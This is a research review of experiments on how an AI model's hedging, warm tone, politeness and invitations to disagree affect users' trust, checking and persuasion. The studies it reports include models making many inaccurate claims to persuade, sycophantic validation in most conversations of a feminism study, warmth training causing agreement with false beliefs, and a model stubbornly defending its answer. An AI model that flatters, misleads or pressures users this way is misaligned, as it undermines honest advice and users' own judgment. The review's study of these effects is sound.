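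The medical experiment offers a rough test of whether hedging some answers makes people rely more on the rest, because its hedges were random. If it did, participants who saw hedges should have agreed with unhedged answers more often than the group that saw only plain ones, which agreed 80.9% of the time. The rate was 79.5% in the first-person group and 84.7% in the impersonal group, so there was no consistent rise. Participants' confidence in the unhedged answers was no higher than the plain group's either.

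Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) ran a more direct test in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They started with recordings of people solving puzzles with an AI model. The person could see the target pattern and described the piece to place. The model chose from 24 similar-looking pieces, and the person could not see which one it had placed. The study had 210 new participants read the conversations in that person's role and decide whether to accept each move or step in. About 64% of the model's moves were wrong.

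Each participant saw one version of the model's messages. The original messages were often vague, so one version added a precise description of the piece. Two others added hedges to that description, one using accurate hedges and the other using hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. To make the accurate hedges, the researchers used their knowledge of the right pieces to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. To make the model's own hedges, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely across the pieces.

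| Version of the messages | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description and accurate hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description and model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

Participants accepted wrong moves 34% of the time when the moves carried an accurate hedge, compared with 59% when the same moves had only a description, a statistically significant difference. With accurate hedges, participants told right moves from wrong ones about as well as another group who could see the puzzle board, but they did not enjoy the conversations more. People who read the original messages rated the interaction smoothest (4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for accurate hedges), although they could not tell good moves from bad.

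The model's own hedges were nearly useless as warnings. The model hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% for moves in general. Participants accepted the correct hedged moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. Poelitz and colleagues did not test that drop separately, and the drop across all correct moves, about 18 points, was not significant (*p* = .09).

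These hedges were close to random, so the worked example predicts that readers would trust unhedged errors too much. Readers did accept those errors more often, at 62% compared with 56% for the same moves with only a description. This six-point gap is weak evidence because each group had 42 people, the researchers report no test of the increase, and they found no significant difference in acceptance between the two groups.

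The accurate hedges produced the opposite pattern. If 64 of every 100 moves are wrong and half of those carry a hedge, 32 of the remaining 68 are wrong, or 47%. Participants therefore had good reason to accept unhedged moves more readily, but they accepted only 37% of the unhedged errors, compared with 51% when no moves carried a hedge. They also thought the model sounded less confident on these unhedged errors (70 out of 100, down from 85). Seeing doubt in some messages may have made them warier of the model in general.

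The idea that hedges make people trust the surrounding answers more therefore has little experimental support so far. It might still hold for regular users. Participants typically spent about 24 minutes on the puzzle study, so they had little chance to learn what a missing hedge meant. Someone who has used a model for months might take a missing hedge as a sign that they can rely on the answer, especially if the hedged answers have often been wrong.

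### Facts compared with tone

In the puzzle study, the description alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, and adding accurate hedges reduced it by another 21. The description let people check the move themselves. For example, someone who had asked for a pink spiral and read that the model had placed a blue one could see the mistake without a hedge.

Facts can also make a model more persuasive when people can't easily check them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for it in conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

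Each model received one of eight instructions. The most effective, to concentrate on facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each additional checkable claim in the conversation. The correlation was 0.77, with a wide plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99, but other changes that made models more persuasive, such as extra training, also tended to increase the number of claims.

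When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, down from 78%. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the false claims caused the extra persuasion, and telling a model to make things up did not significantly change how persuasive it was. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true.

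None of the eight instructions was to hedge, so this research cannot show how much tone matters. The closest to a deferential approach was probably deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. It was less persuasive than the basic instruction, although the models may have done it badly.

The results from the medical search engine and the political conversations are also hard to compare in size, because one is a drop of six percentage points in the share of people agreeing with a medical answer and the other is a shift of two points on an opinion scale. Still, a model can hedge its conclusion in a few words while supporting it with two dozen claims stated as fact. A user who notices "I could be wrong" at the top may still find the claims convincing, and checking them all would take far longer than looking up a single medical answer.

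## How a warm tone affects trust, checking and acceptance

A warm tone could lead people to trust a model more, check its answers less, and so accept answers that are wrong. Suppose a user asks what a repair to an old car should cost, and the model begins its reply with "What a thoughtful thing to ask!" The user may conclude that the model means well and trust it more. They then have less reason to phone the mechanic, and without that call they may never learn that the model's estimate was wrong.

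The evidence that a warm tone makes people trust a chatbot more, and therefore check its answers less and accept more of them, is patchy. People notice warm wording, and those who trust chatbots more do seem to check them less. But the most direct experiment found that warmth did not raise trust. The experiment that tracked checking found no sign that warmth reduced it, yet participants agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers, so warmth may increase acceptance in some other way.

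### Warmth and trust

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth on a subject that participants could not already have opinions about. In the study, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood-barrier system. A group of experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterwards gave their decision and rating again.

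The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used the same prewritten counterarguments with every participant. For half of the participants it was warm, praising their questions ("Great question") and adding emojis. For half of all participants, warm or not, it also contextualized its answers, explaining them through the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. This gave four versions of the assistant, each with 100 to 103 participants.

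The researchers measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Emotional trust was how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. They called the other kind competent trust, but measured it with questions about whether the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity.

| Assistant | Emotional trust | Competent trust | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection |
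|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 points | 40% |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 points | 38% |
| Warm | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 points | 41% |
| Warm, contextualized | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 points | 44% |

Warmth raised neither kind of trust, although participants noticed it, rating the warm assistants 5.41 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.49. Ratings of honesty didn't rise either, though they probably should have if warm wording makes a source seem well meaning. The neutral assistants also scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a friendly assistant with a friendlier one. A cold assistant might have lost some trust.

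*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, found that people trusted a chatbot more, and considered its false health information more credible, when it was highly conversational. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, written in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University article, gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

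Liao and Sundar think the conversational style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. That assumption might make someone doubt that a program could advise a sick person, and a chatty reply makes it less likely to come to mind. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, they said instead that the conversational style made people feel they were dealing with another social being. Both explanations could be right, but the reason for the extra trust is less certain than the extra trust itself.

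The health experiment doesn't show that warmth by itself raises trust, because conversational wording isn't necessarily warm. Sundar describes AI models' conversational delivery as highly specific to the user's question, which makes the answer seem tailored. A chatbot could do that coolly: "You asked about ginger. Do you mean alongside chemotherapy or instead of it?" It isn't clear that tailoring raises trust either, since the contextualized assistants in the flood experiment gained no trust, although an analogy drawn from someone's hobby may be a poor substitute for a direct answer to their question.

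### Trust and checking

Most studies of checking rely on what participants remember or choose to report. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, instead used a browser extension to record which pages 199 participants opened. The participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or neutral chatbot, which got three of the questions wrong. They could look up anything they liked, and a button below the chat opened a web search for the question.

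The warm and neutral answers contained the same information. The researchers wrote the neutral answers using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit websites and less likely to consult other AI tools. They were more likely to send further messages to the chatbot itself, which is not an independent check.

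This is good evidence that trust and checking are linked, but it is less clear which affects the other. Participants rated their trust after the task, so those who looked things up and found mistakes may have trusted the chatbot less as a result. The trust questions were also about chatbots in general, so the answers cannot show whether participants trusted the warm chatbot more than the neutral one.

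Warmth had no detectable effect on visits to websites, use of other AI tools or messages to the chatbot, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. For website visits, the results are compatible with anything from a 90% cut in the odds to a threefold increase.

Visiting websites did not make participants more accurate overall or more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers. That may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France did so. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, when Estonia established a legal basis for internet access. Participants who searched could easily have found a page that seemed to confirm the error. But in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, prompting people to look things up probably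 did help them.

Liao and Sundar tested whether a tool for checking answers would help. One group had no tool, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it before continuing. According to McVerry, the icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked the button became more sceptical and were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so.

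People who chose to click may already have had doubts, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. Even then, a tool like this can only correct errors if it is more reliable than the chatbot. The participants looking up internet access could also check, but the search results could have misled them.

### Agreement with wrong answers

In the search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants' odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm (*p* = .030). The researchers suggest that the warm tone nudged participants towards the chatbot when sources disagreed and they were unsure. Few participants seemed aware of such an effect. Only seven mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of those disliked it. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

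The effect may extend to correct answers. Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with them by nearly as much, about 1.9 times, although this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. This would leave them no better or worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which fits the lack of a significant effect on accuracy.

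The evidence for any increase is also weak. When the researchers analysed all six questions together, the effect of warmth on agreement was not significant (*p* = .077), and the result for wrong answers was one of many they tested. They also excluded people who rushed through the survey and agreed with the chatbot every time. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may have removed some of the people most inclined to rely on a chatbot.

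In the flood experiment, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, at least when it did not contextualize its answers. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, confidence in the experts fell by 11.7 points with the plain neutral assistant and by 4.0 points with the plain warm one:

effect of warmth = 4.0 − 11.7 = −7.7 points

This comes close to isolating tone, because the counterarguments were identical. But the warm answers were also easier to read, and once the researchers adjusted for that, warmth no longer had a significant effect of its own.

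When the assistant did contextualize its answers, warmth seemed to add 4.0 points of persuasion, but this could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's hobbies suit a warm assistant but seem odd coming from a neutral one. They did not test this explanation, and the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Averaged over both kinds of answer, warmth had almost no effect.

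Participants' decisions hardly depended on the version they saw. In every group, 38–44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, more than half of those who had first approved it. Only 11 people in the whole experiment switched the other way. No group reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Still, the lopsided switching suggests that the assistant had considerable influence even without a warm tone. The scenario had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether this influence led to worse decisions.

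Only competent trust predicted whether participants followed the assistant's argument in their decision. Since that scale mostly measured perceived honesty, believing the assistant was honest seems to have mattered more than feeling comfortable with it. But participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have called the assistant honest because they had just sided with it. Participants who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant lower on competent trust but followed it more often.

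Trust and donations also didn't always rise together in an experiment on charity. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to one of eight chatbots about donating. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent but tended to donate more after talking to them, although the chatbots' overall personalities did not affect donation decisions. Across all participants, trust in the chatbot still predicted donating, but this correlation doesn't guarantee that wording that raises trust will also raise compliance.

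### Warmth and changes in belief

The flood experiment held the arguments fixed but concerned an invented city. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied beliefs that people already held. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it, and rated their certainty again.

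The researchers varied the model's instructions, and some of the changes removed much of its warmth. Another model scored its first messages for rapport, which included validating the participant, finding common ground and acknowledging the feelings behind the belief. It also scored them for facts and evidence. The table gives the differences from the standard instructions in standard deviations:

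| Instructions | Rapport | Facts and evidence | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 10.9 points |
| Inform rather than persuade | −1.42 | −0.17 | 11.6 points |
| Keep replies short | −1.12 | −0.35 | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | −0.03 | −1.90 | 3.8 points |

Removing most of the rapport did not measurably weaken the model's effect on belief, but removing the evidence cut that effect by about two-thirds. In a second experiment, a single tailored message, which left no time to build rapport, lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation.

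Warmth may still have a small benefit, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences between versions of at least about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Costello and colleagues also checked whether conversations with more rapport changed beliefs more, and found almost no relationship. The plausible range was about two points in either direction for each standard deviation of rapport.

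Warmth may affect how persuasive a conversation feels more than whether it changes anyone's mind. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The model either argued that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or had no assigned position. The researchers classified conversations as sycophantic if the model kept validating participants or softened its disagreement until it posed no real challenge. Participants in these conversations enjoyed them more, felt that the model was closer to their own views and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift measurably more.

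That comparison is weaker than you would expect from a study this large. About nine in ten conversations counted as sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with. The estimate does not rule out an effect of about half a point on the 11-point opinion scale, and the conversations themselves moved opinions by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. The model also argued in opposite directions with different participants. If sycophancy made it more persuasive in both directions, the shifts could partly have cancelled out in the researchers' analysis.

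By contrast, in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. However, the researchers did not assign advisers to flatter some people and not others, so the flattery may have followed the persuasion. For example, an adviser might praise someone for starting to agree.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments produced warmth in different ways. The two by Yazan and colleagues mostly added stock greetings, praise and emojis, which can seem out of place in a discussion of flood risks. In the conspiracy conversations, building rapport meant responding to a particular person's feelings and values. Adjusting a model's activations while it runs can also make it warmer throughout a conversation, without any fixed phrases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*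 (2025) describes five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made this way, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Training a model to be warm can make it agree with false beliefs, which changes its claims as well as its tone.

The tasks differed too. People deciding on a budget may value competence over friendliness, and Yazan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who want to be accurate find competent but cold sources more persuasive than warm but incompetent ones. In the search experiment, participants had to choose between conflicting facts, which gave a friendly tone more chance to influence their choice. The stakes were low in both tasks, since the flood budget affected nobody and a correct answer in the search experiment earned £0.10. Someone with a real illness might check the claim about ginger far more carefully, or might be more receptive to a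 kind tone.

Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, which is a poor guide to how people respond to an assistant they use every day. A warm tone may become irritating within days, or people might come to trust a chatbot that stays kind for months somewhat as they would a friend. The steering research was better suited to testing this because it assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with different degrees of warmth and had them talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

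One-off comparisons between users can mislead. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed AI users four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. At any one time, enjoyment and perceived intelligence helped explain the link between seeing AI as a social actor rather than a tool and finding it credible, but changes within the same person over time did not show this pattern. People who enjoy chatbots and believe them may simply differ from people who do neither, so making a chatbot friendlier would not necessarily lead a user to believe it more.

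## Polite wording and resistance to being persuaded

Even friendly, correct advice can annoy people because it tells them what to think or do. Polite wording may reduce that annoyance. A model that writes "you might want to consider selling, but it's up to you" leaves the user room to refuse, and people who feel free to refuse may feel less need to resist. Experiments suggest that such wording makes people more likely to grant a request, but the most careful experiments leave the size of the effect uncertain. There is much less evidence that polite wording changes what people believe.

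### Why people soften what they say

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978 and reissued it as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987. The theory starts from "face", the self-image that people want others to respect. People want approval (positive face) and freedom from interference (negative face). Telling someone to sell their car interferes with their choices, and telling them they have misjudged its value withholds approval.

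Speakers can soften the interference by hedging, asking instead of telling, or apologizing for the intrusion. They can make up for a criticism with praise or agreement. They can also drop a hint, such as "That gearbox has done a lot of miles", which the listener can ignore without openly rejecting the advice. In the theory, the amount of softening a remark needs depends on how much it threatens the listener's face:

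threat = social distance + listener's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

The terms have no units, so the formula shows only that each one adds to the threat. A close friend can say "Sell it", but a new employee would probably put it more politely to the head of the company. An AI model is a stranger that takes instructions from the user, so the theory seems to imply that it should use very polite wording. But people may not feel distance from software, or power over it, in the way they do with other people.

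Politeness also makes hedges harder to interpret. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) point out in *Polite But Boring?* that people sometimes say "I'm probably wrong but" when they are fairly sure they are right, and that both sides may recognize it as a courtesy. Users who read a model's hedges as courtesies can't use them to judge how reliable the answer is.

### Reactance

Psychologists explain the urge to resist with the theory of reactance, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. People value the freedom to choose what they do and think. When someone seems to threaten that freedom, people want to restore it, and the simplest way is to refuse. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes reactance as a mixture of anger and counterarguing. People may also dismiss the source as biased or lacking expertise, or hold their original view more firmly.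 They can react this way even when the advice is in their interest.

Controlling language provokes reactance because it leaves no acceptable way to disagree. Fransen and colleagues give the example "No other conclusion makes any sense". *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* contrasts phrases like "you must" and "you have to" with milder ones like "you could" and "consider". *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* reports that meta-analyses reliably link a sense of threatened freedom to reactance and to less persuasion.

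The experiments can exaggerate the effect of ordinary politeness, though. One organ-donation message in this research began "Stop the denial!" and told readers what a reasonable person would do. AI models rarely talk like that, so making an already civil answer more polite should matter less than replacing an insult with a suggestion.

### "But you are free to refuse"

A speaker can also say outright that the listener is free to refuse. Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, had four young people ask 80 strangers in a French shopping mall for bus money. Half heard "Sorry Madam/Sir, would you have some coins to take the bus, please?" The others heard the same request followed by "But you are free to accept or to refuse."

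The extra sentence raised the share of people who gave money from 10% to 47.5%. Givers who heard it also gave more, about $1.04 on average compared with $0.48, although the $0.48 average comes from only four people. The plain request was already polite, so ordinary courtesy can't explain the difference. The sentence also didn't give people any new freedom, because nobody has to give a stranger bus money.

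Later experiments found smaller gains. In 2013 Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies with about 22,000 participants. According to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the technique doubled the chance that people would say yes, and "do not feel obliged" worked as well as "you are free". The effect was weaker when the request was not made face to face, but it persisted even by email. *Free to Say No* (2017) reports two more field experiments in which "feel free to say no" made strangers more willing to complete a survey or lend their phone for a call.

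A newer meta-analysis, co-written by Pascual, who helped introduce the technique, gives reasons for doubt. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) combined 52 experiments with a total of 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44, measured as *g*, a standardized difference much like *d*. Only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.40.

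If 25% of people agree to a plain request, a standard conversion shows that an effect of 0.44 would raise this to about 43%, and an effect of 0.11 to about 29%. The plausible range for the seven better studies is 19% to 41%, so they neither establish nor rule out a substantial benefit. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that research of this kind would produce a statistically significant result only about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected if the phrase had no effect. Published successes may therefore overstate the phrase's effect.

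Fillon and colleagues, like Carpenter, found a stronger effect face to face. Culture might also matter. A 2012 comparison of five countries by Pascual and others found a strong effect in France and almost none in China. However, Pascual, Salanova and colleagues found no significant difference between the two countries in how well the phrase worked in street collections for cancer charities in Shanghai and Bordeaux (*Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?*).

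The same researchers tested requests that combined a reminder of freedom with social pressure. Among 628 passers-by, "you are free to accept or refuse" multiplied the odds of a donation by about 2.6, and "many people have already made donations" multiplied them by about 1.9. The two sentences together did no better than either one alone, and not significantly better than the plain request. A second study of 1,576 people in Tunisia, France and Moldova also found no extra gain from combining them. Pascual and colleagues suggest that mentioning other donors brings back the outside pressure that the reminder of freedom removes. If so, a model that writes "It's your call, though most people would sell" might lose any persuasive benefit of saying "It's your call".

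### Feeling free and agreeing

Reactance is a natural explanation for the phrase's success. Carpenter and Pascual (2016), in *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations*, compared it with the possibility that people are returning a courtesy. In an online survey of 131 Americans, the phrase made a request seem less threatening to freedom than either a plain or a polite request. In field studies with 840 people in France, Norway and the United States, it also gained more compliance than either one. Explicitly granting a choice seems to have an effect beyond that of "please" or indirect wording.

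But telling people they can refuse may do little to make refusing easier. In *Giving people the words to say no*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked students to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would take the phones out of the room. Some students heard that they could refuse. Others also heard what they could say, such as "I'd rather not."

| Study | What students heard | Handed over the phone | Felt free to refuse (out of 7) |
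|---|---|---|---|
| First | That they could refuse | 80% | 4.25 |
| First | What to say to refuse | 70% | 4.71 |
| Second | That they could refuse | 83% | 4.51 |
| Second | What to say to refuse | 78% | 4.83 |

Having the words to refuse made students feel freer in both studies. The drop in compliance was not significant in either study or in the two combined (*p* = .053). Four out of five students who knew only that they could refuse still gave a stranger their unlocked phone, probably because refusing would have felt rude.

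That awkwardness should be much weaker with a chatbot, because the user isn't face to face with anyone. Guéguen and Pascual proposed that their phrase might work by making people feel free, making the decision feel like their own, strengthening their sense of duty to help, or making them feel guilty about refusing. Duty and guilt are plausible explanations when a stranger needs a bus fare, but less plausible when a model recommends selling a car, since the user would not be doing the model a favour.

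These experiments also measured compliance rather than belief. Someone can hand over a coin without accepting any claim, but a user who is told "you're free to disagree" still has to decide whether the repair estimate is right. The phrase might make the user less defensive while reading the estimate, or it might only make the conversation more comfortable. The technique also seems to work best face to face, which a text chat doesn't allow. These limits apply whether or not the model would respect a refusal, which has to be tested separately.

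### Acknowledging the other side

Conversational receptiveness is closer to how AI models handle disagreement. It means using language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues built an algorithm to identify the wording people find receptive. Such wording includes acknowledging what the other person said, pointing out areas of agreement, and hedging one's own claims.

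A receptive model might say, "I understand that the car has been reliable, and I agree that a new one would be expensive. I think selling may still be the better choice." The user can see that the model has registered both objections, but its recommendation hasn't changed.

Receptive wording most clearly benefited the relationship between people who disagreed. When government executives discussed contentious policies receptively, the people they disagreed with saw them as better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors on the other side. Those results are correlations, but the researchers also taught some writers a short recipe for receptive wording, and readers were more willing to work with those writers in the future.

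Readers also found the messages written with the recipe more persuasive, but people may credit a considerate opponent with arguing well and still not change their opinion. The recipe combines hedges with acknowledgement and agreement, so the result doesn't show that hedges help. Hedges might even make a message slightly less persuasive, with the other parts making up for it.

The effect of polite wording is also hard to isolate in studies of AI persuaders. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that people found conversations with GPT-4 more pleasant than those with human persuaders, and that GPT-4 agreed with them more often. But GPT-4 also wrote eight sentences for every two from a human and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model with much less rapport changed beliefs about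 as much. Receptive wording may keep a disagreement going long enough for the arguments to have an effect, which would be useful even if the wording doesn't strengthen them.

### Polite, direct and "leaky" chatbots

Cox and colleagues tested politeness in a chatbot. Their 158 American participants imagined that they had resolved to behave better but were about to lapse, such as a person with high blood pressure who now wanted fast food. They told a GPT-4o chatbot what they planned to do, and it tried to correct them in one or two sentences. Each participant completed one personal scenario and one about society, such as voting or saving water.

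The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions, often beginning with "perhaps" or "have you considered". A third chatbot used a technique called verbal leakage, in which it seemed to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself. For example, when a participant planned to water the plants with a hose, it began "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean" and then suggested a watering can.

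Participants rated each message on seven-point scales. They also described how it had affected their plans, and a researcher who didn't know which chatbot they had used sorted the answers.

| Chatbot | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness | Said they would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 | 33% |
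| Leaky | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 22% |

The polite chatbot caused the least anger, seemed the least threatening and got the highest rating for persuasiveness. Some participants reacted to the direct chatbot as reactance theory predicts. One said it made them "want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew it was right.

The leaky chatbot also used hedges and polite suggestions, yet it seemed as threatening as the direct one. Softeners such as "um" and "maybe" apparently don't help much when the listener can hear the criticism behind them. Some participants enjoyed the leaky chatbot's personality, and others found it rude.

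Politeness also had a drawback. Several people called the polite chatbot bland or generic, and one expected to forget its message. A single session can't show whether people would start ignoring such a chatbot after a few weeks.

The experiment measured ratings and stated intentions in imagined situations, not whether people ate a salad or voted. Even the polite chatbot scored below the midpoint of 4 for persuasiveness. Genç and colleagues recorded decisions about donating and found no effect of a chatbot's overall personality, which included submissive or authoritative wording.

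The comparison also favoured the polite chatbot because it could explain that a meal "could be a healthier option for you", while the researchers told the direct one that it didn't have to give reasons. Cox and colleagues note that participants commented mainly on style, but people don't always know what influenced them, and some complained that the direct replies were too brief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bare commands annoy people, but weaker evidence that politeness persuades them. A fairer test would give both chatbots the same reasons.

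### Arguing with a machine

Reactance is partly an urge to argue back, and people seem to argue less with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to a person. A language model wrote the replies for both groups, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position.

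Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and moved further towards its position. Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in its programming. People who believe this would see little point in arguing. If they don't argue, they don't rehearse the case for their own view, which may leave them more open to the AI's.

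This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiment by Cox and colleagues. Their direct chatbot was the least persuasive, and one participant who used it complained that "the AI seemed to have its mind made up". In Tomaino's studies, the belief that AI has a fixed position was associated with more persuasion. The results may differ because of what the AI was asking for. A command to skip the burger threatens a person's freedom, while an argument for evening exercise leaves them free to do as they like. It may also matter that Tomaino looked at objections people made in conversation, since a user can stop arguing with a chatbot and still reject its advice.

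A deferential tone could either increase or decrease people's resistance to being persuaded. If people hold back because they think arguing is pointless, reading "I could be wrong, and I'd like to hear your reasons" in a model's reply might convince them to try. They would then raise more objections, remember why they held their view, and change their minds less. The tone would reduce the model's influence and also bring out facts that might improve the advice.

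Alternatively, users might take the invitation as a mere courtesy. Someone who thinks a model has no real opinions has little reason to believe its offer to change its mind. That person would still not bother to argue, and the polite wording might remove the irritation that would otherwise have made them resist. In that case, an open tone would increase the model's influence.

Neither set of experiments tests these possibilities. Tomaino varied who participants thought they were talking to, not how open the AI sounded, and participants in the study by Cox and colleagues could not reply to the chatbot's feedback. The nearest evidence is the small correlation that Biswas and Lin found between uncertain wording and challenges from users, but sounding unsure is different from inviting objections. In a proper test, researchers would tell all participants that they were talking to an AI, vary only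 whether it invited disagreement, and record both how often participants argued back and how much their opinions changed.

How users respond to an invitation to disagree could also change with experience. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions for a business case, it defended its original answer harder the more they pushed. Users who accept an invitation to disagree and get that response may argue the first few times and then decide that arguing is pointless.

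## Testing whether a deferential model actually defers

Arguing with a model is worthwhile only if a good argument can change its answer and a bad one can't. A modest tone doesn't show whether either is true, so researchers have to set the tone aside and test what the model does:

- In a hedging test, they compare how unsure the model sounds with how unsure it is.
- In a revision test, they compare how often it changes its answer after a sound correction with how often it does so under pressure alone.
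- In a choice test, they check whether it presents the alternatives fairly and accepts the user's decision, or keeps returning to its first recommendation.

A model can do well on one test and badly on another. The model that recommended selling the twelve-year-old car ignored the mechanic's estimate and kept repeating its recommendation, so it would fail the tests of revision and choice. Its hedges could still have been honest if it would have given different advice on another attempt.

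### Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

Researchers usually estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If the answers agree, they treat the model as confident, and if the answers vary, they treat it as unsure. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, collected 20 extra answers to each question and had a second model check how many of them supported each claim in the original answer. The second model also rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. Each answer then received a score:

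faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

Suppose a model states without hedging that a politician was born in 1961, but only 12 of its 20 extra answers agree. The answer's decisiveness is about 1 and the model's confidence is 12/20, or 0.6, so the answer scores 0.6. A hedged answer with a decisiveness of 0.6 would score 1.

Faithfulness is different from calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time without hedging is perfectly faithful, because its wording matches its confidence, but it is badly calibrated. A good score on this test therefore means that the hedges reflect the model's confidence, not that they reliably indicate whether its answers are correct.

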